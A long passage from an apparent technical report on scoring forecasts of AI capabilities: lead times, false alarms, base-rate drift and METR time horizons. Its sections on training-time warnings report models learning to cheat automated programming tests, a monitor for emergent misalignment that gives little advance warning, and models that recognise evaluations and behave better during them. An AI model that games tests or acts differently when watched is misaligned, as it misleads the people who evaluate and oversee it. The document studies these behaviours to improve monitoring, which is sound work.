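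Hu and colleagues had several advantages over someone forecasting a dangerous capability. They had seen the start of each series they were predicting, and they had thousands of examples of how such series continue. They also expressed the inputs in ways that don't depend on a model's size, for example by measuring computation in relative steps. This may partly explain why their flexible method transferred to larger models when Chen and colleagues' flexible methods did not. Their tasks were multiple-choice questions and similar tests with a simple measure of accuracy, and nobody has a comparable archive of results on how well models can help with weapons design.

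### Testing a feature against the simpler model

A feature is worth adding if it contains new information, there are enough cases to learn its weight, and its relation to the outcome still holds in stronger models. A developer can check all three with one skill score, using the tool without the feature as the reference.

The developer should fit the versions with and without the feature from scratch on the same past cases, because weights learned with the feature present may be wrong without it. Both versions should then forecast the same later cases, from models stronger than any used for fitting. If there are too few strong models to set aside, leaving out one model at a time is a reasonable substitute. A positive score means the feature improved forecasts for models not used for fitting.

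Overlapping features need testing as a group as well as individually. Testing the two ratings Chen and colleagues used one at a time would have suggested that neither was necessary, and a developer who then removed both would have lost the 9%.

The number of cases matters here too. Reading the datasets improved the Brier score by 0.015, the same gain as in the invented 100-case example. If the difference varies as much from case to case as it did there, and the 426 clustered test cases carry as much information as 76 independent ones, the gain is only 1.3 standard errors. The training cases support the ratings more strongly, but those cases came from weaker models.

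When the simpler version predicts equally well, it is the better choice because it costs less to run, its weights are easier to interpret, and it has fewer inputs that can stop working when a developer changes the training recipe.

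## Scoring forecasts of when a capability will appear

The forecasts scored so far were about whether something will happen, or how often. Forecasts of when an ability will appear need extra scores, because a tool can order training runs correctly by when the ability appears and still give no warning. Suppose an ability appears at step 5,000 in one run, 6,000 in another and 7,000 in a third, and a tool flags it at those same steps. The rank correlation between the flagged steps and the actual steps is 1, the highest possible, but the developer has had no time to act.

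### Events, leads and false alarms

Howe, who forecast when small language models would learn to copy repeated text, also set out rules for scoring such forecasts. Howe originally dated an ability to when a run reached half of its own highest score, but one unusual measurement late in training could raise that maximum and shift the date. To keep the definition fixed, the revised rule dates the ability to when the score first crosses a level that is the same for every run. The choice of score also matters. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, the share of exactly correct answers can jump while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly, although some abilities appear suddenly on smooth measures too.

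The lead time is the step of the event minus the step of the alarm. An alarm after the event gets a lead of zero, and a run with the event but no alarm counts as a miss. A long lead means little without a false-alarm rate, because a tool that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest lead possible. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the ability never appears. Howe allows false alarms in at most 5% of such runs and requires at least five of them in each part of the data. Five is still very few, because with fewer than 20 runs a single false alarm exceeds the 5% limit, and a tool can pass only if it raises none.

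Some runs stop before the ability appears, and nobody knows whether it would have appeared later. Statisticians call such a run *censored*. Leaving it out biases estimates towards early events, and counting it as a run in which the ability never appears can turn a correct early warning into a false alarm. Howe puts these runs in a separate class from runs in which the ability can't form. If the forecast is a probability distribution over steps, an analyst can score a censored run using the probability the forecast gave to the ability appearing after the last step. If that probability was 30%, the log score is 1.74 bits.

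### Howe's 30 training runs

Language models use components called attention heads to look back at earlier tokens. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next, so after "A B C A B" the model predicts C.

An induction head relies on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which links each token to the one just before it. Howe used this simpler component as the warning signal, with an alarm that went off when a score for attention to the previous token in the model's first layer reached 0.10. Howe counted the event as having occurred when the model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

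The 30 models each had two layers and learned the same artificial language, in which passages often repeated at varying distances. The models differed only in their random starting point.

The natural reference is a forecast from the training configuration. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training updates before induction heads form is roughly

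updates = 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

where *B* is the number of text sequences per update and *C* is the number of tokens in each. Model size made no significant difference. Across many configurations, the predicted and observed amounts of training text had a correlation of 0.986. But for 30 runs with one configuration, the equation gives the same number 30 times. As with pooled failures, a forecast can do very well across groups and have no discrimination within any of them.

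In Howe's runs, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The table compares the warning signal with two alternatives: a rule based on *training loss* (the model's average prediction error during training), which Howe tested, and a fixed alarm, which is added here as an illustration.

| Alarm | Rank correlation with the event | Median lead (steps) | Alarms in 15 runs where the ability could not form |
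|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token signal reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 | 0 |
| Training loss falls below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 | Not reported |
| Step 5,000 in every run | None | About 1,500 | 15 |

Howe chose the loss rule's threshold with hindsight, which favored the rule. It still gave almost no warning, and in at least one run its warning came 25 steps too late. Loss falls as the model learns to copy, so the rule detects the event while it is already happening. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only test of whether the signal beat the loss rule, and the signal failed that test. Howe now recommends always reporting the correlation and the lead time together.

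The fixed alarm has the longest lead of the three and would have come before all 30 events, but anyone who had seen a few earlier runs could set one. A long lead by itself is therefore not evidence of skill. The fixed alarm goes off at the same point in every run, whether the run acquires the ability early, late or never.

In every run, copying also improved early and gradually before the jump in behaviour, but the timing of this improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump (a correlation of −0.03). A developer who watched only behaviour would have had no useful way to predict when the jump would happen.

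### Runs in which the ability cannot form

The 15 runs in the table's last column are *blocked runs*, which Howe built so that induction could not develop. Ten used the same language without repetition, so there was nothing to copy. The other five used one-layer models, which are too shallow for induction heads to form.

Howe expected the previous-token head to form in the ten runs without repetition and cause false alarms. Its score stayed well below the threshold in all ten, reaching at most 0.061. In this language each token depends only on the token before it, so a model gains nothing from looking further back unless text repeats. These runs were an easy test because removing the repetition removed the reason for both the warning signal and the ability.

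Howe then designed a harder test, a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head helps the model even if nothing repeats. In ten blocked runs with this language, the signal gave ten false alarms, between steps 650 and 4,400.

To remedy this, Howe required a second signal, a small early rise in copying behaviour, at the same evaluation as the first. The second signal was also unreliable alone, giving brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The two signals together gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. In the ten trap-language runs where induction could form, the combined alarm ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had set the combined rule before training these models.

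Howe calls the false-alarm rates "certified", which is too strong, because ten runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Pooling all 33 of Howe's blocked runs lowers that upper limit to about 9%, but most of those runs came from the easy language. If an ability is rare, even a false-alarm rate of a few per cent could make most warnings wrong.

Howe's earlier experiments show that a forecasting tool can be badly misleading if it isn't tested on blocked runs. They covered 466 cases of *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. On arithmetic tasks, no forecasting method could keep false alarms below 5%, because blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs showed just before learning the rule. Another signal had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation but failed on new runs, where it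 raised false alarms in blocked runs. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe made to the training procedure.

### Intervals and blind tests

Howe forecast that the event would occur 975 steps after the alarm, which was the median delay between the signal and the event. Howe then used *split-conformal calibration* to turn this point forecast into an interval, measuring the forecast's errors on 15 of the 30 runs and extending the interval on both sides by a high percentile of those errors. With 15 runs and a target of 90%, the standard formula picks the largest error. If new runs come from the same process as the calibration runs, intervals made this way contain the event at least 90% of the time on average, whatever the distribution of the errors.

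The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. The share of runs in which the interval contains the event is the *coverage*. Coverage means little without the width, because an interval as long as the whole run always contains the event. A standard score combines the two by adding a penalty to the width whenever the interval misses the event. For 90% intervals, the penalty is 20 steps for each step the event falls outside the interval.

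Howe's intervals had no misses, so they score 300. A single interval from step 5,650 to step 7,400 would have covered all 30 events and scored 1,750. Against that reference, the skill of the warning signal is 1 − 300 / 1,750, or 83%. However, a developer could have had the wide interval before training began, whereas each narrow interval became available only about 975 steps before its event.

Howe acknowledges that the first test wasn't blind. For the next tests, Howe published the rule before training any of the models used to score it.

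| Blind test | Events covered | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The first two tests used the original 300-step intervals, and 19 hits in 20 is strong support for them. The third test is weaker evidence. The fixed offset of 975 steps no longer held after changes to the training recipe, so the revised interval ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,500, that interval spans 1,375 steps, nearly as wide as the range of all 30 original events.

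### From small models to a frontier run

These tests are unusually careful for this field. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism first, then look for its beginnings in copies of the model saved earlier in training.

But the result covers one harmless ability in tiny models, and it comes from a single author who kept the registrations in a personal repository. The differences between runs were also modest. The latest event came 1.31 times as late as the earliest, just above the minimum ratio of 1.3 that Howe had required for the experiment to count.

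Howe also examined public models with up to about a billion parameters. In five versions of Pythia, a family of open models, the previous-token head was present one saved checkpoint before copying appeared. All five acquired the ability at about the same point, after 2.1 billion tokens of text, so there were no differences in timing to forecast. Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make the lead uncertain. In OLMo-2, the signal was present at 1 billion tokens and the ability at the next measurement, at 21 billion, so the true lead could be almost nothing or about 20 billion tokens.

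Years before Howe's experiments, researchers had worked out how induction heads form, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model becomes able to plan a cyberattack. Even a promising warning signal could behave like the one in the trap language. A structure that forms before a model can help design a chemical weapon might also form in any model that learns ordinary chemistry.

A frontier developer usually has one full-scale run, so it can't measure how much the timing varies or calibrate an interval on 15 similar runs. It also has no blocked counterpart to test for false alarms. Howe thinks developers could build a library of blocked runs by removing the training data an ability needs. The Deep Ignorance project, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is a partial precedent. It filtered material related to biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion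 parameters, which then didn't acquire the targeted knowledge. Models like these could serve as blocked runs for a biology warning signal, but training one at frontier scale would be very expensive.

### Warnings of harmful behaviour during training

Other researchers have looked for warnings of harmful behaviour, but with weaker scoring. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming tasks whose automatic tests it could cheat. They repeatedly asked the model about a fixed set of cheating solutions. As a warning signal, they measured how often it recognised that a solution was wrong, that the tests would accept it anyway, and why. The signal reached 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before cheating reached a sustained 25% near step 164.

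That lead comes from curves averaged over runs and a threshold that the researchers call descriptive, so it gives neither a lead for each run nor a false-alarm rate. A better test is to compare the signal with the persistence forecast, which assumes that the current rate of cheating will continue. The signal improved on that forecast. Checkpoints where the model cheated less than 5% of the time but the signal was high averaged 37% cheating 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints where the model already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but the signal was low.

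Beigi and colleagues also ran something close to a blocked run. Partway through training, they switched to complete tests that the model couldn't cheat. Cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the signal stayed at about 0.73, more than twice the alarm level. The signal was therefore a false alarm for cheating under the new tests. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, cheating rose to 25% within 22 steps. The signal seems to measure whether the model has learned to cheat, and when it cheats then depends on whether training rewards it.

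A monitor can rank dangerous checkpoints above safe ones accurately and still give little advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor for *emergent misalignment*, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The monitor tracked seven internal directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and separated dangerous checkpoints from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.989. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, giving a median lead of zero.

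The monitor has a high AUROC despite its zero lead time because most checkpoints lie well before or well after the crossing, where classification is easier. Nghiem and colleagues present it as a way to decide, using little compute, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test, and it does that well. Scoring by checkpoint slightly understates its performance, because all five of its false positives came from runs that later became dangerous. A lead-time score would count them as early warnings.

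### Forecasts from smaller models

A developer with only one full-scale training run can still do many smaller ones. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used smaller runs in *SimHack* to forecast, before the target run started, when cheating on programming tests would become dominant. Their simulator tracks the probability of a correct, cheating or other answer to each programming problem, and learns from past runs how rewarding one answer changes the other probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast how a 4-billion-parameter model would behave under eight training recipes.

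The forecast event was the first step at which the model cheated on at least half of its answers. The forecast median was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation across the eight recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of the target recipe to predict five others gave a larger error (23.5%) and a lower correlation (0.67), partly because the median of five runs is noisy.

If cheating never became dominant in a run, Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the time of the event, which makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both the simulator and the real runs have an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which has a low learning rate, probably because nearly all its runs ended this way. Without that recipe, the error rises to 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs. The simulator is still more accurate, but the comparison lacks a simple baseline,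 such as when the event occurred in the small model under the same recipe.

They also scored a cautious forecast, the step by which 20% of runs would be mostly cheating. The score penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount, which suits a developer deciding how long it is safe to train. Here the simulator barely beat the five real runs, with a loss of 0.079 against 0.083.

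An older line of research forecasts how large a model must be before an ability appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in still weaker ones. They measured this shift in small models, fitted a curve to it, and extrapolated to almost no fine-tuning data to forecast the training loss at which a model not fine-tuned on the task will begin to do better than chance.

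The curve was fitted to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The lead here is the training compute of the first model with the ability divided by that of the largest model used in the forecast.

| Task | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
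| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true loss. That tolerance can be large, since in a separate forecast for LLaMA 2, 0.15 nats corresponded to growing the model from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues also used the earliest successful forecast to measure how far ahead they could predict, even on GSM8K, where a later forecast using more data failed. They chose four tasks on which the ability was known to appear, so a false alarm was impossible.

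The LLaMA 2 forecast was that the ability to solve difficult programming problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. All the available versions of LLaMA 2 scored close to zero on these problems. Nobody could score the forecast, because no larger model trained on the same data was available.

Other researchers have studied the measurements used in such forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that measures very small chances of success, so a small model's score can show progress before the model visibly solves anything. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that training loss follows a predictable curve even in models with 4 million parameters, provided researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They could not see the curve with 4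 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but it was accurate with 256.

A forecast like the one for LLaMA 2 needs such a curve to convert a loss into a model size. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extend the curve to larger models. They also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale, so many abilities may have no dependable trend to extend.

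## What happens to the scores when AI systems keep changing

Forecasting tools learn from past AI systems, but developers need forecasts about future ones. Statisticians call a process *non-stationary* if its base rate, its inputs or the relation between inputs and outcome changes over time. AI development changes in all these ways, and two further kinds of change can distort a tool's record:

- The base rate changes, for example when new models fail more often than old ones.
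- The inputs change, as when people give AI systems different tasks or train them with more compute than any earlier model had.
- The relation between input and outcome changes, so that the same training compute produces a more capable model.
- The measurement changes. Better supporting software can raise a test score without any change to the model, a test can become too easy, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.
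- The forecast itself changes the outcome, as when a warning leads to a safeguard and the predicted event never happens.

### A base rate that rises from 10% to 40%

Suppose a failure used to appear in 10% of fine-tuning runs and now appears in 40%. A constant forecast of 40% has a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A constant forecast of 10%, the old base rate, now scores 0.24 + (0.10 − 0.40)² = 0.33. The 40% forecast therefore has a skill of 1 − 0.24 / 0.33, or 27%, relative to the old base rate, but zero skill relative to the new one.

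A hypothetical tool checks each dataset for a warning sign that appears in 60% of harmful datasets and 20% of harmless ones, both before and after the change. At the old base rate, datasets with the sign had a 25% chance of causing the failure, and the others had about a 5% chance. At the new base rate, those chances rise to 67% and 25%.

| Forecast, scored after the change | Brier score | Skill against 10% | Skill against 40% |
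|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every dataset | 0.330 | 0 | −38% |
| 40% for every dataset | 0.240 | 27% | 0 |
| Tool with its old forecasts (25% and 5%) | 0.287 | 13% | −20% |
| Tool with updated forecasts (67% and 25%) | 0.200 | 39% | 17% |

The tool's old forecasts still score better than the old base rate, so a developer who never updated the reference would think the tool was working, even though always forecasting 40% would be more accurate. The tool's AUROC would not reveal the problem, because it stays at 0.70 throughout.

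The odds of failure rose from 1:9 to 6:9, so the developer can correct each old forecast by multiplying its odds by six, which turns 25% into about 67% and 5% into about 25%. This correction requires only an estimate of the new base rate, but it works only if the sign is still as common as before among harmful datasets and among harmless ones.

Comparing skill scores from different periods can also mislead. Before the change, the tool's skill against the current base rate was 8%. Afterwards, with updated forecasts, it was 17%, although the tool was no better at telling datasets apart.

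Pooling the two periods creates false skill, just as pooling common and rare failures does. With 100 cases from each period, the pooled base rate is 25%. Someone who looks only at the date and forecasts 10% for early cases and 40% for late ones gets a pooled skill score of 12% and an AUROC of 0.70, the same AUROC as the tool.

### When people give AI systems different tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains a real example of a rising rate. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. For the shorter tasks, a forecast of 46% for every task in October would have had a skill of 18% relative to a forecast of the March rate, 23%.

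Some of the rise may come from a change in the tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI warned that they may now delegate different ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

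An analyst can check whether a rise from March to October comes from a changed mix of tasks by recalculating October's overall rate with March's mix. Any rise that remains comes from better performance or easier tasks within each kind of task, and this check can't separate the two.

### Whether a fitted trend holds for later models

Many forecasting tools assume a fixed relation between a model's scale and its score on a task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate.

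A trend can also depend on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one group's results rose and fell as models improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. A developer who changes such details between model generations may therefore make a trend stop holding without noticing.

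The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and small models, so it isn't a general probability that a trend will hold. The study also didn't test forecasts of later models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on thousands of open models. For each of six benchmarks, it estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of training compute would exceed. It fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, usually three months later.

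On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A share of 96% would mean that 4% of models exceed the boundary, twice the intended 2%. In the earliest test, the boundary for difficult mathematics was too low for later models because they performed better than older models trained with the same amount of compute.

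Zhang and colleagues scored the boundaries with *pinball loss*, a proper score for forecasts of this type. On later models, the smooth curve's average loss was 21% lower than that of a constant boundary that ignored compute, but only about 1% lower than that of a table with one boundary for each range of compute. The relation with compute mostly held from one period to the next. However, they tested each boundary only at amounts of compute that both periods covered, so the results leave out models trained with more compute than any in the earlier period, which matter most to a frontier developer.

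A forecast based on training compute would have missed a recent acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's finding that an index of the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. A trend fitted to the earlier data would have predicted only about half the gain since then.

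### A forecast from February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on past data to choose one for their January 2026 forecasts. They sorted their 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. This is called an *expanding-window backtest* because the fitting data grow at each step, but they never include later models.

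Each method started from either training compute or release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted a measure of general ability, either users' ratings of chatbots or the first principal component of other benchmark scores. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for models that set a new record.

| Starting point | Direct | Through users' ratings | Through the principal component |
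|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The real forecasts used release date and users' ratings, because the ratings were available for nearly all frontier models. One set of forecasts was for models with simple supporting software, and another was for models with the best available software. The last column shows the best results at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI recorded them.

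| Benchmark | Forecast, simple software | Forecast, best software | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The forecasts for simple software can't be scored fairly against the best results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software and 62.2% with the best public software, so the better software alone added about 29 points. Only a test of January 2026 models with the original simple software could show whether the 54% forecast was right.

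With the best software, the SWE-bench forecast missed by less than the method's typical error in the backtest, but the Cybench forecast missed by more. There are two likely reasons. Pimpale and colleagues noted that developers had put much less effort into software for Cybench by early 2025, so later software improvements could raise scores faster than the past trend. Companies had also begun training models to use much more computation while answering. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves almost entirely to older kinds of models, and they warned that this change could make progress faster than they predicted.

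The RE-Bench miss has a similar explanation. The forecast used scores from tests in which METR had made little effort to get the best performance. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the human expert score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models did so by the end of 2025, which was within the interval, though the interval was almost eight years wide.

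The backtest had given limited information about forecasts this far ahead, because some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the real forecasts looked ahead almost a year. It also didn't include a persistence forecast, which repeats the last known score, among its six methods. Its errors therefore show which method was best, but not how much any of them improved on that simple forecast.

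### METR's estimates of the pace of progress

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend (METR, 2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

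| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Enlarged set, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Enlarged set, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | About 110 days | 10 times |

Starting METR's trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time of AI time horizons from 196 to 109 days on the same tasks, which suggests that progress sped up. Changing the tasks shortens it further, because the new set lowered the estimates for some old models and raised those for recent ones. GPT-4's horizon fell by 57% in one version, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because METR had changed its tasks again by November, that month's estimate is not evidence that progress slowed from January's doubling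 time of 89 days.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. In a year when the horizon grew tenfold, a forecast based on the 196-day trend would be just over a third of the actual horizon. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted the faster pace but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026, the pace was still about tenfold a year.

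A single new measurement can also prompt too large a revision. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, made when the best model's horizon was about five hours. Within about a month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, which led to the conclusion that the forecast was too low. But METR's interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours because few of its tasks were still hard enough, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, close to the original forecast.

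Some of the measured growth in AI time horizons may come from a stretch of the scale where gains are easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so every trend that starts in 2023 includes this easier stretch.

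The growth rate of time horizons is still better established than their absolute length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would move the forecast date for reaching a fixed threshold more than four months earlier or later.

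Even an accurate benchmark trend may not match real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap between them is growing, because the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's own research grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's figures do suggest that performance on real work is well below the benchmark trend, since its agents succeeded at only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The growth rate is harder to judge because researchers choose what to delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as agents improve, success rates will understate progress. A forecaster who cares about automated research should score forecasts against a fixed sample of real tasks, which OpenAI's figures don't provide.

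### Tests that become too easy

When several models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer rank them, and it becomes trivial to forecast the next score accurately. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looked for remaining information in the models' written solutions. For each half-year, the researchers selected tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions to these tasks, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how well new models would do on harder tasks.

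For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of the reference forecast, a skill score of 81%. But the reference forecast was that new models would be as capable as the average model of the previous half-year, which is easy to beat when models are improving rapidly. A reference that added the usual half-year gain would better show how much can be learned from the solutions.

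The results by period are less impressive than the average. In mathematics and science, the judge failed to beat the reference in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The method worked on models similar to those it had learned from but became unreliable when developers introduced a new kind.

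Models that recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 did with almost all of OpenAI's traditional evaluations, cause a different error. If a later model behaves better, but only when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will fall while the rate in real use stays the same. A forecast that correctly predicted the rate in real use would then get a bad score, because it would be compared with the measured rate.

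### When a warning prevents the event

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues coined the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that influence what they predict. This influence can badly distort a score. Suppose that, in the invented example with 100 datasets, a developer audits the 40 datasets with a forecast of 35% and prevents all 14 failures there. The record then contains only the six failures among the 60 datasets with a forecast of 10%.

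The tool was accurate, but it scores badly against this record because its warnings prevented most of the failures. Its Brier score is 0.103, while always predicting the recorded base rate of 6% scores 0.056, so the tool's skill is −83%. Its AUROC is 0.29, much worse than guessing, because every recorded failure comes from the group that the tool called safer.

Retraining on the record makes matters worse. The updated tool would forecast a risk of 0% for the first group and 10% for the second. If the developer audits datasets only when the forecast is above 20%, it will audit none in the next round, and the 14 failures will return. Retraining on those results will restore the original forecasts, and the cycle will repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions, but one of them, that outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecasts, isn't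 met here.

The remedy is to measure what would have happened without the safeguard. For fine-tuning, a developer can train on a random sample of the flagged datasets in isolation and test the resulting models without releasing them. That isn't possible for an attack on a power grid. This problem affects forecasts of capabilities less than forecasts of harm, because tighter security may prevent an attack without making the model less able to carry one out. But a warning that leads a developer to stop a training run or filter its data can also prevent the capability from developing. In those cases, the best evidence may be how the tool performs on smaller models trained without the safeguard.

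### Alarms that fail when the training recipe changes

A developer can reduce a monitor's false alarms by adding features that help it recognise harmless runs. Howe tested this on grokking networks trained to classify images of handwritten digits and found that it can backfire when the training recipe changes. On runs with an unchanged recipe, a monitor that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the network generalised.

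Howe then applied the monitors to runs with altered training, including some that held the overall size of the network's weights fixed. A monitor based only on the size of the weights gave a median warning of zero steps. The combined monitor also lost its warning time, because the altered training disturbed the features that had kept false alarms down. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning.

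The simpler probe isn't always the better choice, because it tends to raise false alarms when harmless runs look like dangerous ones. Howe's best compromise combined the probe with limits on the size of the weights. Howe took these limits from earlier research into why these networks generalise, not from the monitored runs. The combination kept 12,400 steps of warning and missed no events, but it depends on knowing why the networks generalise. Thresholds Howe fitted to one type of network also failed on another, in both directions.

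Changing the training settings also made the fixed 975-step offset unreliable in Howe's experiments with language models. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, made the gap between the warning signal and the ability 2.27 times as long. The original forecast would be about 1,240 steps too early in that case, far outside its margin of 150 steps. Halving the number of text sequences per step had almost the same effect.

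Measuring the signal's timing as a share of the time to the event worked better. Across 80 runs with various recipes, the signal appeared after a median of 84% of that time (range 74% to 90%). Howe has no explanation for this share and recommends retesting a monitor after any recipe change that could affect timing.

### Testing in date order

Randomly splitting the data into fitting and test sets hides most of these problems. If models from the same month appear in both sets, the tool is tested under conditions it was already fitted to. Splitting by date is closer to real use because the tool then forecasts only models released after all those it was fitted to. Chen and colleagues split by model strength for a similar reason, which revealed that some flexible methods did worse on stronger models.

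Testing a method in date order doesn't remove hindsight entirely. Researchers who design a method in 2026 know that reasoning models appeared in 2024, and may choose features that suit those models even if they fit the weights only to earlier data. Forecasts registered before the outcomes are stronger evidence, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes to score them.

The analyst should also recalculate the reference forecast for each new period, whether it is a base rate, the last value or a trend, using the data available just before that period began. Otherwise the reference becomes easier to beat as it goes out of date. An updated reference can be hard to beat, as the previous model's rates were for OpenAI's deployment simulation. Publishing the skill score and number of cases for each period shows whether a good average comes from one favourable stretch. With few cases per period,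 though, the score will vary by chance, so one bad period doesn't prove that a tool has stopped working.

Regular recalibration corrects a tool whose forecasts have become too high or too low overall, but it can't restore lost discrimination. If the AUROC within the recent period has also fallen, the relation between input and outcome has probably changed, and the tool needs new features or new weights.

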